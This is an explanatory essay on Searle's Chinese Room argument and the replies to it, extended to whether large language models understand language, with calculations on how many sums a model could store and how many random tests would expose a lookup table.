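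Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that his room understands nothing, but they objected to his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. They thought his conclusion rested mostly on this premise, and that he could not learn whether it was true from how the room appears, just as someone could not learn about light by looking at a dark room. They said research would have to settle whether the right kind of symbol handling can produce meaning. They expected the answer to favour machines built more like the brain, with many simple units working at once.

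Searle rejected the comparison. Light is a physical effect with physical causes, while zeros and ones, considered as symbols, can cause nothing except the next step of the program. If the Churchlands meant the computer's hardware, it does have causal powers, but strong AI treats it as irrelevant. Searle also took the premise to be a truth of logic, so he thought there was nothing for research to find out.

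Chalmers parodied this reasoning by arguing that recipes are only syntax and syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a crumbly cake. A program on a shelf doesn't think, just as a recipe in a drawer isn't crumbly, but a running program is a physical process. Searle's choice between pure symbols and particular hardware also omits the pattern of causes that a program specifies. Whether the computer is made of silicon or water pipes, the program determines which of its states lead to which others. Defenders of strong AI think that this pattern is what makes a mind. Searle thought that it isn't enough and used the water pipes to show this, but the example only gives us the feeling that waterworks can't understand.

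Searle answered the argument from brain-like machines by imagining a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in such a network. None of them speaks Chinese, and Searle said the gym as a whole has no way of learning what the words mean. Copeland thought the inference from the players to the gym was even worse than the one from the man to the room. He also pointed out that Searle had ignored his own principle that a simulation can lack what the real thing has. The gym only simulates a network, so the network might understand even if the gym doesn't.

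Replacing the brain bit by bit makes the question of understanding harder for everybody. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined swapping your brain cells for chips that each respond to inputs exactly as the old cell did. He wrote mockingly that, on Searle's view, you would keep talking as before "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". In a later version, a patient called Otto gets artificial neurons that Searle operates by radio from the Chinese Room, and neither knows about the other. Otto's behaviour doesn't change, however many neurons Searle takes over.

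If Otto's understanding fades, then at some point he sincerely tells people that he understands English when he doesn't. Searle could accept this, but he would have to dismiss Otto's report of his own understanding while accepting the report of the man in the room as final. If Otto goes on understanding, then parts that follow a program have taken over the job of neurons without any loss. Believers in strong AI would welcome this, but they would still have to explain whether Otto understands because of the program or because of the physical devices that run it, since the case doesn't settle this.

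### Other minds

Another reply is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behavior, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands too. Searle thought this deserved only a short answer. He said the issue was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought the Chinese Room showed that the right computations and the right answers can exist without understanding. He added that his critics could not answer this by choosing to "feign anesthesia", or pretend they had no mental states, because the sciences of the mind take minds for granted, as physics does physical objects.

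If the Chinese Room argument works, this answer is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which things understand. Searle said more about that when he discussed a robot that combines all the earlier suggestions. Its brain-shaped computer simulates every synapse, and the robot behaves just like a person. Searle agreed that it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to believe that this robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought that once we discovered it ran on a program, we would see it as an ingenious dummy. He said we credit apes and dogs with mental states partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes and skin and are made of similar stuff to us.

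Being made of similar material to us is a reasonable clue that dogs have minds, but this clue wouldn't help us judge visitors from another planet. Searle himself allowed that Martians might have minds and a different chemistry. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think after learning that our heads are full of meat. Searle would say that the aliens are wrong about us, but he doesn't say what they should have looked for instead.

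The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty with an example. Somebody asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you say 12, but what you consciously experienced hearing was "what is the sum of 10 and 14". If understanding is a matter of conscious experience, you misunderstood the question even though you answered it correctly. If this happened every time, nobody else could tell, and it is hard to see how you could have learned to speak. Followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein conclude that understanding depends on using words correctly, not on private experience. Searle would not accept this, but his view means that somebody could do arithmetic perfectly and explain every step without understanding any of it, and no test would reveal the difference.

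### Slow rooms and doubtful intuitions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's most persistent critics, called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story built to draw out a particular reaction. He thought the reaction depended on leaving things out, above all speed. A man working through the program by hand might take months to produce a single answer. Dennett held that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself isn't intelligent in any practical sense. Pinker compared the slow room with the Churchlands' magnet, since slow computation doesn't look like understanding, just as slow waves don't look like light.

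Maudlin seems to have been right to disagree with Dennett. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Harnad dismissed the idea that computation turns into thought at the right speed as ad hoc speculation. So the room's slowness gives us a reason to doubt our first impression of it, which was all that Pinker needed, but it doesn't show that the room lacks understanding or that a faster machine has it.

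Ned Block wrote in his commentary on Searle's original paper that the argument gets its force from intuitions that certain things don't think. He said we might have to give up these intuitions, because intuitions are sometimes wrong and because people and certain robots might turn out to belong to the same natural kind, in which case we should adjust our idea of understanding to fit. Scientists have often corrected everyday ideas in this way. Churchland and Churchland recall that the poets Blake and Goethe couldn't conceive that light might consist of small particles.

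Searle had said that he needed only clear cases, and the man's ignorance of Chinese is surely one. Block questions the further intuition that nothing else in the room understands Chinese either. That is much less clear, because nobody had ever encountered a room that could hold a conversation. In 1990 Searle denied that his argument had anything to do with common sense, because he took the gap between symbols and their meanings to be a matter of logic, but he wouldn't have needed the thought experiment if logic could settle the question.

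### What each side has to assume

Searle needs the man's word to be good evidence of whether there is any understanding of Chinese, and it is only if whoever understands is conscious of understanding. Searle didn't state this assumption when he first published the argument. Harnad, who accepts the argument, states it explicitly and complains that Searle hid it behind the "weasel-word" intentional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle did equate the observer-independent intentionality he cared about with conscious intentionality.

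A critic can therefore say that the man understands Chinese unconsciously. Harnad admits that Searle has no real defence against this, but doesn't think he needs one. People know some things unconsciously, as when you can't recall a phone number but your fingers can still dial it. But Harnad thinks this makes sense only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and only for short periods. Exchanging letters for a lifetime in a language you can't consciously read would be more like sleepwalking. This is a sensible account of what we usually mean by understanding a language, but it doesn't exclude a second mind that is conscious of its own Chinese. To exclude that, Searle also needs the premise that Copeland attacked, at least as it applies to understanding.

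Supporters of the systems and virtual mind replies can show that Searle's argument has a gap without assuming anything about minds. To claim that the room understands, however, they have to assume that the right organisation is enough for understanding, whatever implements it. Good answers in Chinese support that claim only for someone who already accepts behaviour as a sign of understanding in machines, which Searle doesn't.

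The robot reply works only if meaning depends partly on links to things outside the head, and if a robot can have the right links even when none of its parts knows about them. Anyone who accepts this reply must also give up strong AI in the form that Searle attacked. Defenders of the brain simulator reply can keep that form of strong AI if the pattern of firing is the only thing about neurons that matters for understanding. Searle assumes that something else about neurons matters too, but he never said what it was.

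## Whether the argument applies to language models

When Searle imagined a program that could pass for a native speaker, no such program existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment as late as 2001 because such a program was still science fiction. Developers have since built something very close to it, by methods quite unlike Schank's. His team wrote its programs and data by hand, and the programs produced a sentence or two about restaurants that rarely surprised anyone, whereas a language model can produce pages of text that its developers didn't expect.

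*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether such models understand language. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, thinks that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way people understand quantum mechanics, whose equations we can use to make predictions without deeply grasping why they are as they are. The encyclopedia also raises a worry about Searle's side. If a system used language as well as people do in every context, and we still denied that it understood because of a thought experiment, "real" understanding would be something that nobody could test for.

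Whether language models understand is a broader question than whether Searle's argument applies to them. The argument might apply to them but be unsound, or it might be right about Schank's programs but not apply to language models.

### Comparing the room with a model

Searle's argument is about running a program, regardless of where the program came from. It therefore doesn't matter that programmers wrote the rule book in his room, while a language model's weights come from training. Developers normally don't change the weights after training ends, and the software that uses them is an ordinary program. The model would give the same answers if a typist had entered the same billions of numbers by chance.

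Searle's man handles whole Chinese characters, while a model turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. Chalmers argued in 1992 that this kind of difference protects a system from the Chinese Room argument. In a program like Schank's, the symbol the program handles is itself supposed to mean "hamburger". In a network, a single number means nothing, and any meaning belongs to a pattern across thousands of them. So a man who finds no meaning in the individual numbers may be looking at the wrong level. This is a reason to doubt Searle's claim that syntax can't produce semantics, but the argument still applies to language models, because a computer handles the numbers by their form alone, which is all that Searle's first premise requires.

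A programmer could open one of Schank's programs and point to the restaurant script, but nobody can do this with a language model's 405 billion weights. Searle's argument still applies, because none of its premises depends on anyone being able to read the rule book, and the man in the room never needed to know what it was for. But Searle told his readers that the book contained rules for matching shapes, and that description leaves out most of what we would like to know about a language model.

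A person with pencil and paper could do all of a model's calculations, rolling dice to choose each token according to the probabilities he had worked out. Each new token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. For Llama 3.1 405B, at one multiplication a second, he would need nearly 13,000 years to produce a single token.

In this version of the room, if somebody sends in the Chinese for "What is 2 + 2?", the man does hundreds of billions of multiplications. He may understand every one of them, but he doesn't know that anybody has asked him to add 2 and 2.

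### The flashcard sorter

*The Flashcard Sorter* (Brinz, 2025) revises the thought experiment to include training. In it, you volunteer for a university study sorting flashcards with pictograms on them. Each day you receive a parcel containing boxes of cards. You take out all the boxes but one and, following a rule book labelled MODEL, sort cards from your own stack into a new box. You then compare the new box with the one you left in the parcel, and follow a second rule book, TRAINING, to rewrite the rules in MODEL based on how the two boxes differ.

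In the next phase you use every box in the parcel, fill several new ones and send them back. Each morning one extra card arrives, and you use TRAINING to change MODEL in response. Eventually you put TRAINING away and just sort.

Each box represents a word, and each card in it is one number in that word's vector. The parcel is the text that a user types. In the first phase, the box you leave behind is the next word, which you are trying to predict. The extra card is a person's rating of your answer. Developers also use such ratings to adjust a model after it has learned from text.

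After some months the police take you to the station. The pictograms turn out to be ancient Egyptian numerals, and you have been explaining to terrorists how to build bombs. You protest that you were only shuffling cards, but the police say you must have understood. Their evidence is the kind that people offer for understanding in language models:

- Your answers were as good as an expert's.
- Boxes for similar words contain similar numbers, and their arrangement matches the structure of the real world.
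- You adjusted the box for "trigger" according to whether the words before it were about detonators or emotions.
- MODEL is in your handwriting, so you learned its rules.
- Some of your training boxes encoded pictures of bombs.

Brinz thinks you could rightly insist that you understood none of it. Critics had said that Searle's argument doesn't apply to systems that use vectors, learn from data or connect words with images. The sorter does all of this and still doesn't know what the boxes mean. Brinz concludes that if Searle's argument shows that running a symbolic program isn't enough for understanding, it also shows that running a language model isn't enough. He doesn't claim that the argument is sound, and he says his version has all the same problems.

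That conclusion seems right, but the example does less to show that nothing in the story understands bombs. Your defence is only about you, while the police's evidence is about the boxes and the MODEL book. A supporter of the systems reply could therefore say that the system understands bombs even though you don't.

### Fixed rules and hidden workings

Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room convinces people because of how they picture it. The trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, is just as hard if a self-driving car replaces the trolley. But Kim thinks the Chinese Room depends on the image of a man turning the pages of a fixed book. The designers wrote the book's rules in advance, and its symbols have only the relations the rules spell out. The man can't tell whether a question is about geography or feelings. Kim considers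 this a fair picture of AI in 1980 but a poor one of AI now.

Much of Kim's evidence concerns the representations that networks form during training. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board, and found that its internal states mirrored the eight-by-eight grid. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that Llama 2 models, which had learned only from text, represented where places are and when events happened. Altering the relevant units also changed the models' answers about place and time.

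Kim also cites findings that models trained on pictures and models trained on text become more similar internally as they improve. Gröger and colleagues (2026) later showed that the size of the networks accounted for much of the overall similarity, as Kim acknowledges. After they corrected for size, concepts that were close together in one model still tended to be close together in another.

Kim bases the claim that models have some access to their own workings mainly on experiments by Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic. Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept, such as ships, to a model's activity and checked whether the model then reported that concept. The most capable model, with the best settings, did so about 20% of the time, well above the rate for random patterns. Kim also reports that Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 openly available models and found no sign that a model's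 answers about language matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's.

A chatbot's statements about itself in ordinary conversation are much weaker evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words, and also when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it.

A defender of Searle can reply that none of this evidence is about the man in the room. If he did a language model's calculations by hand, and someone added extra numbers to them as in Lindsey's experiment, he might produce the Chinese for "I notice a thought about ships" and pass it through the door without knowing what it meant.

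Searle did not depend on the page-turning image as much as Kim suggests. He also had the man simulate every neuron in a brain, and he later imagined a hall full of people doing the work of a network. Kim says the room's rule book captures almost none of the world's structure, but a book that let the man pass for a Chinese speaker would have to capture a great deal of it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out, for example, that the book would have to handle sums on any numbers people asked about. A language model's rules are also normally as static in use as the man's, because developers usually fix its weights before releasing it.

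Kim doesn't claim to refute Searle and accepts that the formal argument may survive. Kim proposes splitting understanding into capturing the world's structure, having access to one's own states, and having conscious experience. Kim thinks language models capture a lot of structure and have slight access to their own states, and that nobody knows whether they experience anything. Kim leaves open whether structure and access alone would count as understanding. Harnad, who thinks understanding has to be conscious, would say they wouldn't.

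### A map of meanings

The writer Robert Wright goes much further and declares the Chinese Room argument dead in *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in the newsletter Nonzero. Searle had written that a computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". Wright answers that a language model places words in a space arranged by meaning. In his simplified example, one axis measures how deadly an animal is and the other how fast it is, so a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Real models have thousands of dimensions, which nobody programmed, and they place "shoe" closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright thinks the manuals in Searle's room had nothing like this, since they only gave rules for turning one string of signs into another.

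The forum post *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots* makes a similar argument, based on the claim that the middle layers of language models represent meanings in much the same way whatever language the text is in.

Searle's defenders can say that a map of words is still only syntax. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) counts all relations among words as syntax and only their links with the outside world as semantics. Wright anticipates the objection and replies that many models now handle images, so you can point your phone at an apple and ask what it is. But Searle had already considered a robot with a camera and said the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

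Rapaport doesn't think that calling a language model's processing syntactic settles whether it understands language. At the lowest level of description, a brain only fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this produces meaning. He asks whether stringing words together by their probabilities could produce meaning too.

Wright also relies on a proposed definition, that a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way human brains do when people experience understanding. He sets consciousness aside because we can't check for it in a machine. He says language models have some but not all of the elements of understanding. Searle would reject the definition because it makes understanding a matter of processing information, the view he was attacking.

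If the man ran a language model by hand, its map of meanings would be in his rule book. If such a map amounts to understanding, then something in the room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Wright has really found new evidence for the systems reply, and it is better than what the reply's supporters had in 1980, when they could point to little besides the quality of the answers.

### The octopus

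Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however much text it receives. Their conclusion is close to Searle's. They use "form" for things such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the link between form and something outside language, in particular what speakers are trying to communicate.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. It handles small talk well. Then the castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, or how to fend off an approaching bear using only sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will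 fail here, because it has no idea what coconuts or sticks are.

Searle never expected the man's answers to reveal that he didn't understand Chinese, whereas Bender and Koller thought that a lack of meaning would show in the answers. They tried the bear question on the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other was a piece of dialogue that never answered the sum. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

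Five continuations are weak evidence for a claim about every such model. GPT-2 had also started to write fiction, where characters can get sums wrong, so its answers didn't prove that it couldn't add. In any case, the claim soon proved false. In the same year, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that it had trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did well on sums with three-digit numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, noted that by then models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

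Arithmetic was a poor choice of example for Bender and Koller's argument. They compare learning a language from text with learning Java from code without seeing what the programs do when they run. They say a learner could not work out from the code how to execute it. But text about arithmetic contains the answers as well as the questions. A learner who had read "3 + 5 = 8" and enough other sums could work out how to add without knowing what any numeral stands for.

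Bender and Koller also argued that, without learning meaning, the octopus could keep up its impersonation only by memorising infinitely many messages and their replies, because people always have new things to say. This overlooks the possibility that a procedure could generate the replies. The occupant of Levesque's Summation Room can answer endless new sums using one small table and a few rules, and may not know what addition is.

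None of this refutes their main claim. They accept that if models trained without parallel texts learned to translate accurately, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could say that accurate addition doesn't require understanding either, as Searle said of his adding machine. But then the claim could no longer be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

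### Can text be about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can have internal states that are about things in the world. They find five senses of "grounding" in the literature, including a word's links to sensory images and its links to other words. They think the sense that matters here is reference, as when "Paris" refers to Paris. Linking the word to a picture of Paris isn't enough, because something then has to make the picture a picture of Paris.

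On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but nothing gave them that function, so they can't misrepresent it. A model's states can carry information about Paris indirectly, because what people write about Paris depends partly on what Paris is like. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly suggests that any grounding in language models comes from the traces left in language by people talking about things.

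Human feedback can then give the states the function of tracking how things are. Predicting text rewards a model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. When people rate its answers for accuracy, training on those ratings favours internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for states to have this function.

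Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant sense of grounding but maintains that the problem is unsolved. Brinz notes that Harnad also believes language models are ungrounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything, so Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Reference would at least answer Searle's complaint that a computer's symbols are about something only for the people who use it.

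Their theory resembles that of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state needs the right history to mean anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, though his account seems to leave room for machines that learn. On such theories, the typist's accidental copy of a model would give the same answers but have no meaning in it. People who find meaning in a model's training history therefore have to accept Searle's claim that running the program isn't enough. But they also have a reason to think that a language model could have meaning that an adding machine lacks.

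This theory has more trouble with numbers than with cities, because the number four can't cause anything, whereas Paris can affect what people write. Developers can reward a model for correct sums, which favours internal states that lead to the right numerals. But the rewards can't settle what those states are about, since every correct addition can also be read as a correct multiplication. If anything in the training can settle it, it is the rest of the text, where people use the same numerals to count things such as hamburgers.

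## Why stored answers cannot cover long sums

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which Ned Block published a year after commenting on Searle's paper, describes a machine that could keep up a conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. Block was arguing against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything people say to it.

A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing all the conversations in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that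 begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers would have thought of it first. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we can't judge his own ability from moves the grandmasters chose.

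Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, but he didn't think the process had to be the human one. He thought that if we met Martians who traded and argued with us as equals, it would be prejudice to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked quite differently from ours. By the same reasoning, a language model could be adding even if it used a method that no school teaches.

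*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows that it lacks intelligence, so we don't need to look at its inner workings. A single correct total doesn't show whether a machine looked it up or worked it out, because the digits are the same either way. Over many sums, however, a machine that only looks up answers will reach a sum whose answer it hasn't stored.

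Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He started from an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour-long conversation. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only needed to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is. He added that if matter somewhere could be divided infinitely, the machine's tapes might fit inside a human head.

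This is a fair answer to someone who is defining the word "intelligent". But someone testing a real machine wants to know how it gets its answers, and can ignore any explanation that needs more storage than exists. Turing may have thought so too. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Jack Copeland found a similar reply, based on the practical limits of storage, in Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast.

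### The Summation Room

Levesque used the limits of storage against Searle. Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rule book, and assumed that the man would still not know Chinese. Levesque pointed out that this depends on the book. If it taught Chinese through English, with vocabulary, grammar and plenty of examples, anyone who memorised it would learn Chinese. Such a book would be no use to AI researchers, because it relies on a reader who already understands English. Searle needs a book that lets the man fake Chinese without learning it, and Levesque claimed that no such book could exist.

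Nobody knows what a rule book for Chinese would look like, so Levesque used his Summation Room instead, where the person only has to add twenty ten-digit numbers written on a sheet of paper. The person doesn't know how to add, and Levesque described four books that might help.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number on the sheet to find the chapter and the second to find the section, and continues until he reaches an entry with the total, which he copies out. Levesque agreed with Searle that this isn't adding, even if the person has memorized the book.

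Book A would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque put at about 10<sup>100</sup>. The usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer 10<sup>80</sup>. In 2009 Levesque thought that 10<sup>20</sup> numbers was about the most anyone could store. If the book covered only that many lists, the chance of finding a random list in it would be 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>.

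Book B is a pamphlet. It contains the table of single-digit sums and four short procedures, each of which uses the one before:

1. Look up the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Add one digit to a three-digit running total, using three look-ups. To add 7 to 156, the person looks up 7 and 6 and gets 13, so the last digit is 3. He looks up the 1 from 13 with the 5 and gets 06, so the middle digit is 6. He looks up the 0 from 06 with the 1 and gets 01. The new total is 163.
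3. Go down a column of twenty digits, adding each one to the running total.
4. Do this for all ten columns, starting from the right. If the units column comes to 163, write down 3 and start the tens column with a running total of 016.

In total, the person makes 600 lookups in a 100-entry table. He only needs to know how to find a row and a column and how to copy digits.

Book C relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries. The person adds each number on the sheet to a running total, keeps the last ten digits, and notes any eleventh digit. At the end, he follows further instructions to turn those notes into the first two digits of the answer. Book D is like Book B, except that the person adds two columns at a time.

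| Book | Sums stored | How the person gets the total | Is he adding, according to Levesque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10<sup>200</sup> | Looks up the whole list | No |
| B | 100 | Works through one column at a time | Yes |
| C | 10<sup>20</sup> | Adds whole ten-digit numbers one by one | Yes |
| D | 10,000 | Works through two columns at a time | Yes |

Levesque counted Book C as addition in base ten billion, with each ten-digit number treated as a single digit. But if the sheet had only two numbers, the person could get the answer from the device in one step, and Levesque said this would not be adding. The table is the same in both cases, but a single look-up doesn't show how to handle a longer list, while the rest of Book C does.

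Levesque admitted that, strictly speaking, Book B teaches somebody to add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. We call this adding as a "courtesy" because we can see that one more page would make the book work for any list, which no extra page could do for Book A.

Levesque thought no trick could produce the totals without using either a table or addition. If there are too many answers to store, a person has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If this works for any list and uses no outside help, he would call it addition, however strange the method.

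He gave an example from multiplication. The school method takes about *n*² steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers, but in 1962 Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published one that takes about *n*<sup>1.58</sup>. For thousand-digit numbers, this reduces a million steps to about 57,000. The new method looks very different on paper, but everyone agrees it is multiplication.

Levesque didn't prove that there is no other trick, but his claim is nearly true by definition. A method that gives the right total for every list without storing the totals must work them out. For the same reason, we can't infer from the claim which method a particular person or machine is using.

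### How long a sum could a language model store?

The same count works for a language model, and two numbers are enough. There are 10<sup>*n*</sup> numbers with up to *n* digits, so there are 10<sup>2*n*</sup> pairs of them. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each weight takes up 16 bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The model can then hold at most 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits of any kind of information. A plain table of sums would need this much space:

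| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits for each answer | Bits for the table | Compared with the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 11 | 1.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> | Less than a millionth |
| 5 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 18 | 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | About 1% |
| 6 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 21 | 2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> | About 130% |
| 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 35 | 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 220 million times |
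| 40 | 10<sup>80</sup> | 134 | 1.3 × 10<sup>82</sup> | About 10<sup>69</sup> times |

So the table fits easily at five digits but is slightly too big at six. Since 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 have the same answer, a smaller table could store each pair once and fit at six digits, but it would take up two thirds of the model, leaving a third for everything else the model does. At seven digits, even the smaller table is nearly 80 times too big. Levesque put the limit for an ordinary home or office computer at about the same point, pairs of six-digit numbers.

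Building a bigger model hardly helps. Each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so a model would need more than a hundred times as many weights to store sums one digit longer. The school method needs only one more column. The table grows exponentially with the number of digits, and computer scientists usually treat methods that grow this way as workable in principle but not in practice.

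A model also could have seen only a tiny fraction of long sums in training. Even if each of the roughly 15 trillion tokens in the training text of Llama 3.1 405B had been a separate sum of two ten-digit numbers, the model would have seen fewer than one in six million of the possible pairs.

None of this rules out a table for short sums, and a model might store some answers and compute others, as people do.

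### How many sums does a tester need to try?

Nobody can check all 10<sup>80</sup> pairs of forty-digit numbers, so a tester has to use a sample. Suppose a model has a table that covers a fraction *f* of the possible sums and gets all the others wrong. If the tester picks *k* sums at random, the chance that the model gets them all right is *f*<sup>*k*</sup>.

- A table that covers half the sums passes 20 random trials about once in a million attempts.
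- A table that covers 90% passes 100 trials about once in 38,000 attempts.
- A table that covers 99% passes 100 trials more than a third of the time, and the tester needs about 700 trials to bring this below one in a thousand.

A model with a trillion weights could store at most about 120 billion answers to sums of forty-digit numbers, so the chance that a random sum is among them is around 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. One right answer is therefore practically enough to show that the model didn't look up the whole answer.

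The sums have to be random, though. People asked to make up a long sum tend to type one like 123456789 + 987654321, which has probably appeared in print many times. A published set of test questions may also end up in the training text of later models.

Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten, so the chance that a carry gets through the next ten columns is one in ten billion. A model whose method fails on such chains could still pass thousands of random trials. Passing them shows that the model isn't using a table, but not that its method always works.

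The formula *f*<sup>*k*</sup> is also too strict for real models, which make occasional mistakes. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) derived a version that allows for errors. He compared it to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, at least half the board is probably red. If a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions, the chance that it gets more than 75% of *k* random questions right is below *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. This is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000.

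Shieber took the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another by answering random questions. For example, someone might claim that two huge diagrams of dots and lines have different structures. To test the claim, you secretly pick one diagram, redraw it with the dots moved around, and ask which one it was. If the structures were the same, the person could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

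Shieber used this argument to defend the Turing test against Block. Sampling shows that a machine can respond sensibly to a large share of all possible questions, and physics limits how many replies it can store. Shieber first estimated that the universe could hold no more than 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A memorising machine of that size would run out of replies after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, the machine would run out within five minutes.

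*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refined these figures. A machine the size of the universe could last 37 seconds, but signals would take billions of years to cross it. When Shieber also required the machine to fetch its replies in time, the limit fell to 27 seconds. At a more realistic storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a ball of memory with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds.

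A table of sums can also be too large for the universe to store. Shieber mentions a lower estimate of the universe's storage capacity, based on work in quantum gravity, of about 10<sup>120</sup> bits. That isn't enough for a plain table of the sums of every pair of sixty-digit numbers, even though any one pair fits on two lines of a notebook.

Shieber accepted that Block's machine is logically possible, so he offered a proof that has a tiny chance of error and relies on some weak assumptions about physics. He also didn't claim that passing the Turing test proves intelligence, because some other argument against the test might succeed. He didn't try to rebut Searle's argument, which he said rested on an "article of faith that is too woolly to argue against".

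Shieber also noted that this kind of proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Anyone else has to trust that the questions were random and that the machine didn't have them in advance. The same is true of a screenshot of a chatbot adding two very large numbers, since whoever posted it may have tried several sums and kept the one that worked.

### Compressed tables

The count is for a table that stores every answer in full. Computers routinely compress data, so perhaps a model could store a compressed table in much less space.

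A table of sums can be compressed because sums are full of regularities. The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so you don't need to store it separately for every pair. The next digit depends only on the next two digits and on whether there was a carry. Removing all this repetition leaves a small table of single-digit sums and instructions for combining them, which is Book B. The compressed table is therefore a procedure, because somebody has to work out each answer from the pieces. A table of random numbers has no regularities, so it cannot be compressed this way.

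So the objection doesn't support the idea that a model stores the answers to long sums, but it does show that the count proves little. A model that adds forty-digit numbers must use some regularity in addition, though not necessarily the one schools teach or in the same way for every digit.

Another difficulty is that Book B itself contains a table. Its user retrieves 600 answers to get one total, so it may seem arbitrary to say that he computes while the person with Book A only retrieves. The newsletter Computer Things discusses the same trade-off in mental arithmetic, using the idea of memorising the multiplication table up to 99 × 99, which has 4,950 entries without repeats. You could then recall 14 × 87 in one step. With only the ordinary table, you have to break it up into 4 × 7, 4 × 80, 10 × 7 and 10 × 80, and keep the four results in mind while you add them to get 1,218.

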